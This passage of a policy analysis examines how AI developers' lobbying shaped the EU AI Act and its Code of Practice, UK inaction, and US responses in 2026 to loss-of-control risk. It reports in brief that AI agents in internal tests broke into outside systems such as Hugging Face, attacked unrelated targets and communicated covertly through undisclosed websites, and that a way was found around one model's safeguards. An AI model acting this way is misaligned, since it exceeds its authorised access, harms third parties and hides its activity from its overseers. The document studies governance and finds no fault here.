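The European Union has a binding law on frontier AI, which Congress has not passed. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks, and the code that explains how to comply lists loss of control alongside biological weapons and cyberattacks. The United Kingdom hosted the first international summit on these risks in 2023 but had no law on them by September 2026. OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Meta dealt with both European and American officials, so if these companies' wishes decided how governments rank risks, the rankings should be similar.

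### What companies asked for in the AI Act

The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the Act sorted uses of AI by risk. It would have banned a few, placed strict duties on "high-risk" ones such as hiring and policing, and left most others alone. That design suits present harms such as discrimination, which arise when organizations use AI to make decisions about people. It did little to address loss of control. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger had earlier proposed red lines for AI that people can no longer understand and control, but the Commission's expert group did not take him seriously, according to *Byte by byte* (2023) by Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate influence on EU policy.

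General-purpose models such as GPT-3 did not fit this scheme, and some lawmakers wanted to treat them all as high-risk, which OpenAI opposed. Perrigo (2023), in *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*, used official records to reconstruct a June 2022 meeting at which OpenAI employees raised the issue with the Commission. That September, OpenAI argued in a white paper that GPT-3 was not high-risk "by itself", although customers could use it in high-risk ways. The white paper described the company's precautions against misuse at length and appeared to suggest that they were enough.

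In June 2023 the European Parliament adopted a text without the automatic high-risk label. It gave a shorter list of duties to developers of "foundation models", an earlier name for general-purpose models. OpenAI told Perrigo that it had supported the new category. But Google and Microsoft had also argued against the label, and Axel Voss, a conservative member of the Parliament, thought the label would cover many harmless activities, so OpenAI's effect is hard to separate from theirs.

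The Parliament then negotiated a final text with the Commission and the member states. Companies had far better access to these talks than their critics did. By November 2023, senior Commission officials had reported 97 meetings on AI that year, 84 of them with companies or trade associations and 12 with civil society groups. Corporate Europe Observatory obtained position papers that Google and Microsoft had sent to governments. The table compares the main requests with the Act as adopted in 2024.

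| Request | Who made it | Final Act |
|---|---|---|
| No automatic high-risk label for general-purpose models | OpenAI, 2022; also Google and Microsoft | Granted |
| Duties only for the most capable models | Microsoft, October 2023 | Partly granted: safety duties for those models, transparency duties for others too |
| No special tier for advanced models | Google, October 2023 | Refused |
| No compulsory checks by independent experts | Microsoft, September 2023 | Granted: developers may test in-house |
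| No disclosure of copyrighted training material | Google, Microsoft and Meta, 2023 | Partly refused: developers must publish a summary of their training data |
| Codes of conduct in place of binding duties | France, Germany and Italy, November 2023 | Refused, though a voluntary code became one way to comply |

Microsoft also asked lawmakers to exempt models that a company does not place on the market. This would have exempted models used only inside a company, where loss of control can also occur. The final duties apply to models on the EU market, although they also cover risks that arise while those models are being developed. Microsoft's request would have reduced its obligations for every type of risk, so it isn't evidence that the company specifically wanted to exclude loss of control.

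### Mistral, Aleph Alpha and three governments

The most effective resistance came from European start-ups. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy proposed codes of conduct for general-purpose models, initially without sanctions, according to Euractiv's *France, Germany, Italy push for ‘mandatory self-regulation’ for foundation models* (2023). The three governments located the risks "in the application of AI systems rather than in the technology itself", in a paper quoted by TechInformed. Opponents of SB 1047 made the same argument in California the following year, and in both cases it did not address loss of control.

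The German start-up Aleph Alpha had made this argument in its lobbying papers. Corporate Europe Observatory (2024) counted 12 meetings between the company and German ministers or state secretaries from June to November 2023. The French start-up Mistral had only 22 employees, but its main lobbyist was Cédric O, a former digital minister who owned shares in the company. While in office in 2022, O had said Europe needed more regulation. Another French founder, Stanislas Polu of Dust, attended a dinner with President Macron and then wrote that he had been able "to say something one week" and hear the state announce it the next.

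These companies had a clear aim and direct channels, so the case meets the first two steps of the test for influence, and it plausibly meets the third. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2023) wrote that the three governments changed course under pressure from domestic AI companies. Polu's remark is direct testimony, although he had reason to exaggerate his importance. But the governments also wanted national AI champions for their own reasons. In April 2023, before Aleph Alpha's series of meetings, an internal memo advised the German economy ministry to make itself "visible" in AI.

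Some critics suspected that Mistral was lobbying on behalf of Microsoft. MLex's *Mistral AI, Microsoft talks overlapped with lobbying EU AI Act* reports that the two companies were negotiating a partnership while Mistral sought looser rules. Microsoft announced a €15 million investment in February 2024. The overlap does not show that Mistral acted for Microsoft, because Mistral had enough reason of its own to oppose the rules.

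The negotiators reached a deal in December 2023 after 36 hours. They dropped most of the duties that the Parliament had proposed for all general-purpose models, including checks for effects on fundamental rights, and kept heavier ones for the most capable models. Under the articles quoted in *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025), a model poses "systemic risk" if it has high-impact capabilities. The Act presumes that a model has these capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in the American state laws. Developers of models with systemic risk must assess and mitigate that risk. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, only GPT-4 passed the threshold at the time, so Mistral and Aleph Alpha avoided the heavier duties. Mistral's chief executive called the Act "perfectly manageable".

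The deal shifted Europe's priorities toward large-scale dangers, although neither start-up had asked for that shift. Both wanted less regulation of models in general, but the duties they helped to remove concerned fundamental rights, and those concerning large-scale dangers remained. The Act's preamble mentions both intentional misuse and unintended problems of control.

### How the Code of Practice was drafted

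The EU AI Act did not specify in detail how a developer should assess a systemic risk. The European Commission left that to a Code of Practice, which 13 independent experts began drafting in September 2024 with about 1,000 participants. Three of the four working groups dealt with safety and security for the most capable models, according to the *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). Yoshua Bengio chaired one of those three.

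Developers again had better access than others. *Coded for Privileged Access*, by Corporate Europe Observatory and the German group LobbyControl, describes dedicated workshops where developers met the chairs. The reported guest list included fifteen American companies, nearly half the total. Civil society groups attended crowded online meetings where they needed a slot to speak and had to submit questions beforehand. They got one workshop of their own, after the third draft, when only minor changes were still possible. Google still complained to the Commission in January 2025 that other participants heavily outweighed developers, who were in fact outnumbered. *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* (Nemitz and Oueslati, 2025) reports that, as the text neared completion, leading American companies also saw the latest version when others could not.

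The hardest choice for the drafters of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI was which risks companies would have to assess. The second draft separated systemic risks, which every signatory would have to assess, from additional risks, which signatories could merely consider. It put large-scale illegal discrimination in the compulsory group. Google and Microsoft, in identical wording, asked the drafters to make it optional, and the third draft did so. This is stronger evidence of influence over how risks are ranked than anything in the American cases, because the companies asked for a particular risk to be moved down and the next draft moved it. The drafters may still have had their own reason, since the AI Act already dealt with discrimination through its rules on high-risk uses.

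The final Code appeared on July 10, 2025. CSET lists the four risks that signatories must always assess:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats
- loss of control
- cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation

They must also look for other risks to public health, safety and fundamental rights. If a risk is unacceptable, they must reduce it and repeat the assessment. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) describes considerable tension during the talks over whether to focus on extreme risks or give equal weight to fundamental rights. The outcome was nominally a compromise, but the four named risks are mostly traditional AI safety concerns.

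The drafters kept the duty to assess loss of control partly because companies focused on other issues, with documented objections to provisions on copyright, discrimination and outside evaluation. One participant told Corporate Europe Observatory that companies had resisted outside evaluation and risk mitigation, but called this "nothing compared to what we have seen on copyright". The drafters could also cite the Act's preamble to justify including loss of control, and Bengio had warned about it for years. Several large developers already covered the risk in their own safety frameworks, so a duty to assess it changed less for them than a duty to check the copyright status of their training data.

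The duty is also fairly flexible, since developers write their own safety frameworks and decide how much risk to accept, as they do under the American state laws. *Global AI Governance Overview* criticizes the Code for demanding measurable risk tiers and thresholds without explaining how to turn them into a working system. The companies succeeded in removing other duties, but because this one is flexible, that doesn't show they would have tolerated a strict rule on loss of control.

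### Who signed the Code

Signing is voluntary, but a signatory that follows the Code is presumed to comply with the Act. The Commission said it would check other developers more strictly, according to Mondaq. That gave companies a reason to sign. Nemitz, a former Commission official, and Oueslati argue that companies also had leverage, because some officials had come to judge the Code's success by whether large technology companies signed it.

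Amazon, Google and Microsoft signed the code of practice, according to EPR's *Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Other Tech Corporations Sign Code of Practice*. OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral and Aleph Alpha also signed. Elon Musk's xAI signed the chapter on safety and security, which contains the duty to assess loss of control, but declined the chapters on transparency and copyright.

Meta refused to sign any part of the Code. It had called the second draft "regulatory overreach" in a confidential paper in early 2025, and in February it said it would not sign. On July 18 Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, wrote that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI". Meta's own framework did not cover loss of control at the time, so the Code would have required more new work from Meta than from Anthropic or Google. But Meta's stated objection was that the Code went beyond the Act, and xAI's choice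 suggests that the safety chapter was not the main obstacle for every reluctant company.

### What the Omnibus postponed

The duties for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. The duties for high-risk uses were also due to start in August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments, postponed them. According to the National Law Review, the Omnibus entered into force on July 27, 2026, and moved the duties to December 2027 and August 2028. The EU can therefore already require a developer to assess loss of control, but an employer that uses AI to screen job applicants has more than a year before the high-risk rules apply.

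The delay compounds the change that Google and Microsoft won in the Code. One argument for making discrimination an optional risk to assess was that other parts of the Act covered it, but the Omnibus postponed those parts. In early 2025 the Commission had also dropped a proposed directive that would have helped consumers claim compensation for harm from AI. Deregulation in the EU has therefore mainly lowered the priority of present harms.

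Company pressure is only one possible cause of the delay to the high-risk rules. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *NGOs accuse technology companies and associations of lobbying the EU* reports that Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl claim the wider Digital Omnibus was largely the result of lobbying by large technology companies. The Commission attributed the delay to late technical standards, which companies needed in order to comply. The rules also affect thousands of banks, hospitals and manufacturers, many of which had their own reasons to want more time.

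The American government had pressed for a broader delay. In April 2025 its mission to the EU sent the Commission a letter opposing the Code (Euronews, 2025), and according to Corporate Europe Observatory the letter also urged pausing the Act's implementation. The EU instead kept the rules that mainly affect a few American developers and postponed those that affect much of European business. This choice is hard to explain by the influence of American companies alone.

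Although the Omnibus weakened some protections against present harms, it added bans on AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material, which apply from December 2, 2026. These bans protect identifiable victims from practices that few people defend, whereas rules on hiring software impose costs on many ordinary businesses.

### The Bletchley summit and the missing British bill

In Britain, AI companies had access to the government before it settled on a policy. In May 2023 Prime Minister Rishi Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and according to the government, they discussed existential threats among other subjects. Two weeks later he announced a summit, and the government chose misuse and loss of control as the summit's two main themes. Leading developers published their safety policies before the summit at the government's request. At the summit,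 held at Bletchley Park in November, several of them agreed to let governments test new models before release.

The executives may well have helped put loss of control on Sunak's agenda. But Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton were giving similar warnings that spring, so he might have taken up the issue without the meeting. The developers' commitments were voluntary, and the summit did not settle whether they would accept legal duties.

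In July 2024, the Labour government said it would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation to place requirements" on developers of the most powerful models, according to Computer Weekly's *The upcoming King’s Speech*. A draft was due by the end of that year, but none appeared. Mondaq's *King's Speech 2026* (2026) found no dedicated AI bill in the government's program for the next session. There was still none in September 2026, under a new prime minister, Andy Burnham.

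In May 2026 the Labour backbencher Alex Sobel proposed emergency powers to shut down data centers or AI systems that posed a catastrophic risk, according to Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems*. The campaign group Control AI backed him, but the government rejected the idea. Sobel also introduced a bill to prohibit superintelligence, which Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* says is unlikely to pass without government support.

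The reasons for the delay are uncertain. Davé (2026), in *AI Report Card Update!*, suspects a "Washington effect", in which American opposition to regulation discouraged other governments from regulating. The UK government's renaming of its AI Safety Institute in February 2025 fits that explanation. However, the first deadline passed before Trump took office in January 2025, so American opposition cannot fully explain the delay unless ministers anticipated his policies. Parliament was also occupied with a long dispute over AI and copyright.

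Evidence of direct company pressure on the British government is weaker still. No public document comparable to the Google and Microsoft papers in Brussels shows a named developer asking British ministers for a specific change that they then made. Companies may have influenced Britain indirectly if they helped persuade the Trump administration to oppose regulation and the British government followed its lead. Proving this would require showing both that the companies changed American policy and that British ministers acted because of that change.

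Britain had practical reasons to worry about US policy, and a minister could fear losing access to American models even if no company threatened to withdraw them. The Trump administration blocked testing bodies outside the United States from examining certain frontier models before release, and the British institute had only recently resumed that work when Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* reported on it in October 2026. Britain also has no frontier developer of general-purpose AI of its own. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) cites research that found developers had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK, and 11% in the EU, compared with the United States.

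The government changed course soon after the summer's incidents. In early October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, was still refusing to "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". He claimed that copyright law already made it illegal to train a frontier model in Britain. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) quotes a lawyer who considered this an overstatement. On October 12 Narayan promised to amend a cybersecurity bill to protect organizations from "loss-of-control" risks. The Ada Lovelace Institute objected in ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* that his plans placed no obligation on developers.

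The clause the government then proposed went further. According to Smith, it would let ministers inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, require them to test their models, and impose sanctions if they refused. It could cover a developer if an energy company or data center relied on its model. These powers would apply mostly to American companies, which is hard to reconcile with a policy of simply following Washington. The incidents are a better explanation for the clause. They were break-ins, so a cybersecurity bill was a convenient place for new rules on loss of control.

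### The same companies under different institutions

Google, Microsoft and OpenAI argued for lighter rules in both the United States and Europe, but governments there prioritized different risks. American federal policy put misuse first. The EU made loss of control one of four risks that developers must consider, and lowered the priority of discrimination. Britain gave misuse and loss of control equal prominence at the Bletchley summit, then imposed no duties on developers for either. A general wish among companies to keep governments focused on misuse can't explain all of these outcomes.

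Government institutions may explain more about which risks are prioritized than company influence does. Security officials, who have traditionally focused on hackers and weapons, have played a large part in American AI policy. The EU's AI Act excludes military uses, and the Commission asked outside experts, some of whom had studied loss of control, to draft its Code of Practice. The British government had a large majority after July 2024 and could have passed a frontier AI bill at any time, so the obstacle was its own priorities more than a divided legislature.

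The comparison is imperfect because companies may accept a duty in one place that they would resist in another. The European duty to assess loss of control lets developers decide how much risk is acceptable, so their signatures are weak evidence of how they would respond if they could not make that decision themselves. Their response would be better evidence if the Commission used its new enforcement powers to keep a model off the market because its developer might not be able to control it.

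## What happened when developers asked for action on loss of control

In the second half of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic publicly asked governments to do more about loss of control. If leading developers set governments' priorities, policy should have moved toward that risk. The policy response is only a partial test of their influence, because other companies disagreed, the requests came during an election campaign, and the risk was becoming harder to ignore. Both companies' AI agents had reached outside computer systems without authorization during testing, most famously in the July break-in at Hugging Face.

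### The requests

Both companies had raised the subject in June, before that break-in. Sam Altman and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief executive and chief scientist, proposed an international organization that could coordinate action, "including slowing frontier development when needed", according to Gizmodo. A week earlier, Anthropic had written that slowing AI development worldwide "would likely be a good thing" if it were possible. The requests became more specific from July. The first statement in the table is taken from *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, a blog post by thezvi that reproduces it, and the rest are from the companies' own publications.

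| Statement | Request to governments | What the authors bound themselves to do |
|---|---|---|
| "Pacing the Frontier", July 28 | Support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI research | Nothing |
| OpenAI, September 9 | Require testing, independent assessment, stronger cybersecurity, incident reports and monitoring of models at the few largest developers | Slow or stop work on systems that OpenAI cannot sufficiently safeguard |
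| "We Must Pace the Frontier", September 12 | Require other frontier developers to match Anthropic's commitment, help companies in democracies coordinate, and seek coordination with authoritarian states | Give outside evaluators continuing, employee-like access to Anthropic |
| "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2", November | Pass a law covering risk assessment, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, "speed limits" on self-improving AI, and pacing | Take first voluntary steps toward the same rules |

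"Pacing the Frontier" was a statement by employees, though OpenAI and Anthropic later endorsed it. Fortune (2026) counted more than 1,200 signatures, including those of Pachocki, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, and Anca Dragan, who heads safety and alignment at Google DeepMind. The signers warned that AI might soon automate AI research and then advance faster than people could understand or control it. They wrote that competition discourages every company and country from slowing down alone. They wanted the means to slow down later, which might include ways for rivals to check each other's training runs. They did not call for a stop or a pause, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out. A government could have met much of the request by paying for research.

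OpenAI asked for much more in September. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane (2026), wrote that voluntary commitments were no longer enough and urged Congress to pass mandatory rules before it adjourned. Two of his proposals dealt directly with loss of control. The first would require developers to monitor their models for misalignment, which he defined as pursuing an objective in ways that violate human intent or established boundaries. The second would require them to notify any organization whose security their models had circumvented, if the models materially accessed or damaged its systems or confidential information.

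OpenAI's proposed notification rule would probably have covered the break-in at Hugging Face. California's SB 53 might not have, because nobody was hurt. But the notice OpenAI proposed would go to the victim, and the company had not yet worked out which other incidents developers should report to the federal government.

*OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (Stanciuc, 2026) also lists compulsory alignment tests before deployment among the requests. Lehane's text mentions such a test only as a safeguard that OpenAI had introduced for its own model, Astra. The difference matters because a legal requirement to pass the test could have stopped a release, whereas a company can change its own policy.

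Three days later, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing down in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. AI had begun to speed up its own development, and the agents at Hugging Face had attacked targets unrelated to their task. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm of agents could take over the internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He thought an extra year or two of research could greatly reduce these dangers. He had seen little point in a pause in 2023 because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about them.

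Under the pacing Amodei proposed, companies would keep training models but take longer to make them safe, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had done so. The evaluators would work inside each company, much as some bank supervisors do, check its training processes and finished models, and report incidents. Getting companies to agree on how fast to proceed was harder, and Amodei wrote that some forms of agreement were "legally challenging" and needed government support. OpenAI's lobbying filing for that quarter listed antitrust protection for companies that share information, which suggests that the legal obstacle concerned OpenAI too.

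### Anthropic's earlier pledge to pause

Anthropic had previously made a firmer promise in its safety policy, which until February 2026 committed it to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that month that Anthropic had dropped this pledge and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Embedded evaluators can tell the public whether Anthropic keeps its promises, but the company did not restore the pledge to pause in September.

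OpenAI was also restating an existing commitment. Lehane wrote that the company's Preparedness Framework already required it to slow or stop unsafe work. The April 2025 version of the framework also allowed OpenAI to relax safeguards if a rival lacked them. Both companies had thus made some of their precautions depend on what competitors did.

That is consistent with their argument for government action. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares their position to one in which each side does better by pressing ahead, whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither did. A developer in that position can sincerely want a rule that binds everyone and still refuse to slow down alone. But asking for such a rule has little effect on the company unless the government agrees, so officials had reason to look at what the companies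 did as well as what they asked for.

By the end of November, Altman had promised to match Anthropic's commitment on embedded evaluators, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Anthropic had begun working with evaluators, according to Amodei (2026) in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. But the companies had not given them full employee-like access, partly to protect intellectual property, according to thezvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

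In the same essay, Amodei called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", though he said Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. He also opposed any broad federal override of state safety laws and any weakening of companies' liability for harm.

### The companies and investors that disagreed

Meta's chief scientist signed the July statement, but Kahn (2026) reports that in May Mark Zuckerberg and the investor David Sacks played a key role in persuading Trump to postpone the executive order on testing advanced models. This is good evidence that the two men influenced the postponement, but not that they chose the terms of the voluntary version Trump signed in June.

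After Amodei's September essay, Zuckerberg suggested that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary. According to ETV Bharat, he noted that Meta had delayed its own Muse model over safety and security concerns. OpenAI also paused part of its development after the Hugging Face break-in. These examples show that a company can slow down without a common rule, but they don't show that every competitor would, and a short delay is easier to sustain than a long one.

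Elon Musk of xAI wrote "Dario is right", but added that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding them would help against misuse by customers, but would not have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face, which happened during an internal test.

Sacks objected in August that Amodei wanted a "DMV for AI", a reference to the state offices that license American drivers. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*, answered that many industries thrive under safety regulation. Other critics close to the White House said the rules would protect the leading companies, according to NDTV's *In Shift, OpenAI Calls For US Regulations On Most Powerful AI Models*.

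OpenAI and Anthropic also disagreed about open-weight models. Lehane warned against turning frontier safety into "open-weights policy by another name" and noted that OpenAI had signed the open letter defending such models. Anthropic did not sign it. In Anthropic's reply, published a few days before "Pacing the Frontier", Amodei warned about authoritarian governments and about criminals using AI for cyber or biological attacks, according to the software developer Simon Willison. Amodei added that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open-weight models. In July, he emphasized misuse when discussing open models and signed a statement about loss of control when the subject was automated research. A company can emphasize different risks depending on the policy under discussion, so one statement is a poor guide to how it ranks them.

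OpenAI's lobbying did not always match its public position. New York Assemblymember Alex Bores accused technology companies of paying lobbyists and trade associations to oppose policies the companies support in public, and cited OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat compulsory outside audits in states including Massachusetts, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Lehane wrote the same day that OpenAI supported independent audits in the Massachusetts legislation. OpenAI may have changed its mind or may have supported a weaker version of the audits it had fought. Its dated letters to the Massachusetts legislature would show which.

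### How governments responded

The Trump administration had become more cautious about AI before the July break-in. *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (Klare, 2026) dates the change to the executive order of June 2 and a national security memorandum four days later. On June 10 Amodei asked for more than the order provided. He wanted mandatory outside testing of cyber, biological and autonomy risks, with the power to block or revoke a model's deployment, according to California Insider.

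The administration showed that it could act forcefully against misuse when it used export controls to halt Anthropic's Fable model that month. Fortune (2026) reports that the controls also covered Mythos and followed the discovery of a way around Fable's safeguards that could have given users Mythos's full cyber capabilities. Possible misuse thus led to a binding restriction, while actual break-ins by AI agents later led to a voluntary agreement. But the type of risk may not fully explain the different responses. Export controls already existed and suited a model on sale to customers, whereas no established power covered an agent that escaped from an internal test. The administration was also in a bitter dispute with Anthropic at the time.

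Trump resisted new controls throughout the summer. In August he opposed efforts in Congress to regulate AI, according to PYMNTS's *Trump Pushes Back on AI Rules as Congress Weighs Tighter Controls* (2026). On September 8 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States could not pause "because the Chinese won't pause". After Amodei's essay, Trump rejected a slowdown and said that "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Axios reported that Trump also dismissed guardrails, writing that the only one AI needed was a strong and smart president.

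Beijing did not welcome the essay either. The Chinese newspaper Global Times called it an attempt to hold back China's AI development and preserve American dominance. That reading had some basis. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei also backed restrictions on selling advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. A government has little reason to join a slowdown that it expects to lock in its rival's lead.

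Even so, the United States and China agreed in September to a hotline for reporting AI incidents and to a wider dialogue, and Amodei later praised the White House for these steps. The steps met part of the July request for international work, but a hotline lets one country notify the other of an accident and does not slow AI development in either.

The closest federal response to the companies' requests was the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed on September 29. It is a single page. IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* describes four layers of oversight that each company agreed to set up:

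- controls on what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, including controls to keep them from hacking other systems
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that receives the auditors' reports and makes sure the company fixes problems

The first layer covers both misuse and loss of control. It lists cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and models that gain access to technical systems "in unintended ways". Including the last of these gives loss of control more weight than it had in the administration's earlier instructions to its AI testing center, where every example of a risk concerned weapons or cybersecurity.

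The Accord creates no legal duty. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the Accord neither sets up a government-appointed auditor nor prescribes a single method of testing. None of its four layers requires a company to notify the victim of a break-in, to stop a dangerous training run or to slow down. The text leaves open the possibility of the steps becoming law "over time".

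Satya Nadella of Microsoft, Lisa Su of the chipmaker AMD and Amazon founder Jeff Bezos attended the meeting but did not sign, according to the Hindustan Times article *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Zuckerberg, who had opposed a government testing regime in May, signed and called the Accord a starting point for industry standards. Trump said he was also considering a ten-member committee to oversee AI safety.

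The day after the signing, an official of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection and competition law, confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. Axios reported that the inquiry had begun before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. If so, neither that disclosure nor the September requests could have prompted the inquiry, though either could have widened it.

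Congress passed no law on loss of control, but its members started preparing for more incidents. The House's new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, led by Democrats George Whitesides and Don Beyer and Republican Nathaniel Moran, had more than two dozen members by the end of November. Lau and colleagues report that it plans to draw on members' contacts in industry, government and the intelligence agencies when it looks into malfunctions.

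Members of Congress also proposed stricter rules and more scrutiny. Lori Trahan's redraft of the FRONTIER Act would cover self-improving AI, the subject of Amodei's first warning. Democrats, who won both chambers in the midterms, signaled that they would examine how AI companies disclose safety incidents. The Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, asked for the government to have authority to halt the deployment of models that pose a catastrophic risk. Congress itself was also a source of delay, as some incoming committee leaders lobbied against creating a select panel on AI to protect their own committees' powers.

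California adopted binding rules faster. In September Governor Newsom signed two bills on outside evaluation and auditing, SB 813 and AB 1405, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*. OpenAI endorsed both on September 9, after the legislature passed them and at about the time Newsom signed. Lehane acknowledged that OpenAI had not previously endorsed some of the bills it now supported. The endorsement may have made signing slightly easier for Newsom, but it came too late to influence the legislature's vote.

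### Three explanations

One explanation is that developers have little power when they ask for restraint. Anthropic and OpenAI asked for mandatory federal rules and had none by early December. In May, by contrast, Zuckerberg and Sacks asked Trump to postpone an order and he did. But Trump already disliked regulation, so companies may simply have succeeded when they asked for what he wanted. Anthropic was also poorly placed to persuade Trump's administration, since he had called the company's people "leftwing nut jobs". But OpenAI had better relations with the White House and also failed, which makes the first explanation more convincing.

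The failure may be temporary. Congress had less than three months between OpenAI's request and early December, and an election fell during that time. Many successful bills take longer to pass, and the next Congress may be more receptive.

A less charitable explanation is that developers got the voluntary arrangement they preferred. The Accord lets companies choose their auditors and work out standards among themselves. Lehane had offered to build industry standards "with or without government support", and Amodei had proposed voluntary standards while legislation was pending. This explanation fits Meta well, because Zuckerberg had fought government testing and then signed an agreement that did not require it.

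It fits Anthropic poorly, because Amodei had asked for mandatory testing in June and wrote in November that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution. OpenAI is a mixed case. It publicly asked for binding rules, but Bores accused it of resisting audits in the states, and its president, Greg Brockman, had helped fund the super PAC that campaigned against Bores. Brockman gave that money before September, so it doesn't show that OpenAI's later request was insincere.

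The incidents are a third possible cause. Both companies had asked in June for ways to slow AI development, but governments took most of their action on loss of control only after agents had broken into outside systems. On September 4, before either company's September statement, the lead sponsors of three state AI laws called the agents' behavior a "warning shot" in a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026). Britain and Australia also moved toward new rules that autumn, Australia after the intrusion into its health statistics portal.

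But the state lawmakers also called for initiatives to "pace the frontier", the phrase that the developers' employees had used in July. The break-ins gave officials a reason to act, and the employees' statement may have given them a way to understand what had happened. OpenAI and Anthropic presented the Hugging Face episode as both a security lapse and a warning about AI systems that pursue goals their developers did not intend, which is a form of agenda-setting even if no law results.

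Developers also control much of what government officials know about such incidents. Reuters found that OpenAI's agents had communicated without authorization through more than ten previously undisclosed websites. Agents had also turned a German website into a bulletin board, and company officials knew for weeks without disclosing it. If the companies had disclosed less, the incidents would have had less political effect, whatever they asked Congress to do.

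On present evidence, the incidents explain the increased attention to loss of control better than developers' requests do, and the administration's dislike of regulation explains why the federal response was voluntary. The evidence is weaker on whether OpenAI also privately preferred a voluntary response.

Drafts of the Accord, with the companies' comments, would help show whether the companies influenced it. If OpenAI or Anthropic asked for legal duties and the White House removed those duties, the companies lacked influence. If a company asked for the word "voluntary", it got what it wanted. Internal memos from the Commerce Department and the National Security Agency could show whether officials began their work on loss of control after a break-in, a company briefing or neither.

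A vote in the new Congress on a bill with penalties and limits on self-improving AI would be another test. If developers' lobbyists work for the bill and lose, that would support the view that developers are weak when they ask for restraint. If the lobbyists try to remove the penalties, that would suggest that developers preferred voluntary rules. If incidents are the main cause of official interest, that interest should rise after each new break-in and fade during quiet months, even if the companies keep repeating their warnings.

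## The claim that existential-risk talk protects incumbents from competitors

When OpenAI and Anthropic asked for binding rules on frontier AI in 2026, critics close to the White House replied that such rules would protect the leading companies. This accusation, which dates from at least 2023, is that leading developers encourage fear of catastrophe because frightened governments respond with licenses, compulsory tests and paperwork. These can cost a small company nearly as much as a large one, so they may ruin a newcomer while barely affecting an incumbent, a company that already leads its market. The incumbent then benefits overall because it faces fewer rivals.

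Open-weight developers could lose the most from a licensing law, because they cannot control what people do with a published model. Such a law could therefore remove the cheapest substitute for the incumbents' paid services. Companies can sincerely, and even justifiably, fear existential risk while trying to shape the details of the law.

### Bootleggers and Baptists

The theory behind the accusation comes from the economist Bruce Yandle, who reviewed proposed regulations for the US government in the 1970s. Yandle (1983) recalled in *Bootleggers and Baptists* that he had expected businesses to welcome his help against costly rules, but some industry representatives were afraid he would get rid of those rules.

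His example was the laws that closed bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists campaigned for these laws because they objected to alcohol. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, favored them because the closures removed their legal competition for a day. Officials were content because the laws were easy to administer.

In *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* (1999), Yandle added that bootleggers care about a rule's details more than its purpose. They would support a ban on selling alcohol on Sundays but not a ban on drinking it. One of his examples was the 1977 Clean Air Act, which required expensive scrubbers at every new coal-fired power plant, even those burning cleaner coal. Environmental groups mostly approved, and so did producers of dirty coal in the eastern states, because cleaner western coal lost much of its advantage. Yandle saw stricter standards for new plants, exemptions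 for existing ones and rules prescribing a particular technology as signs that bootleggers had influenced a regulation.

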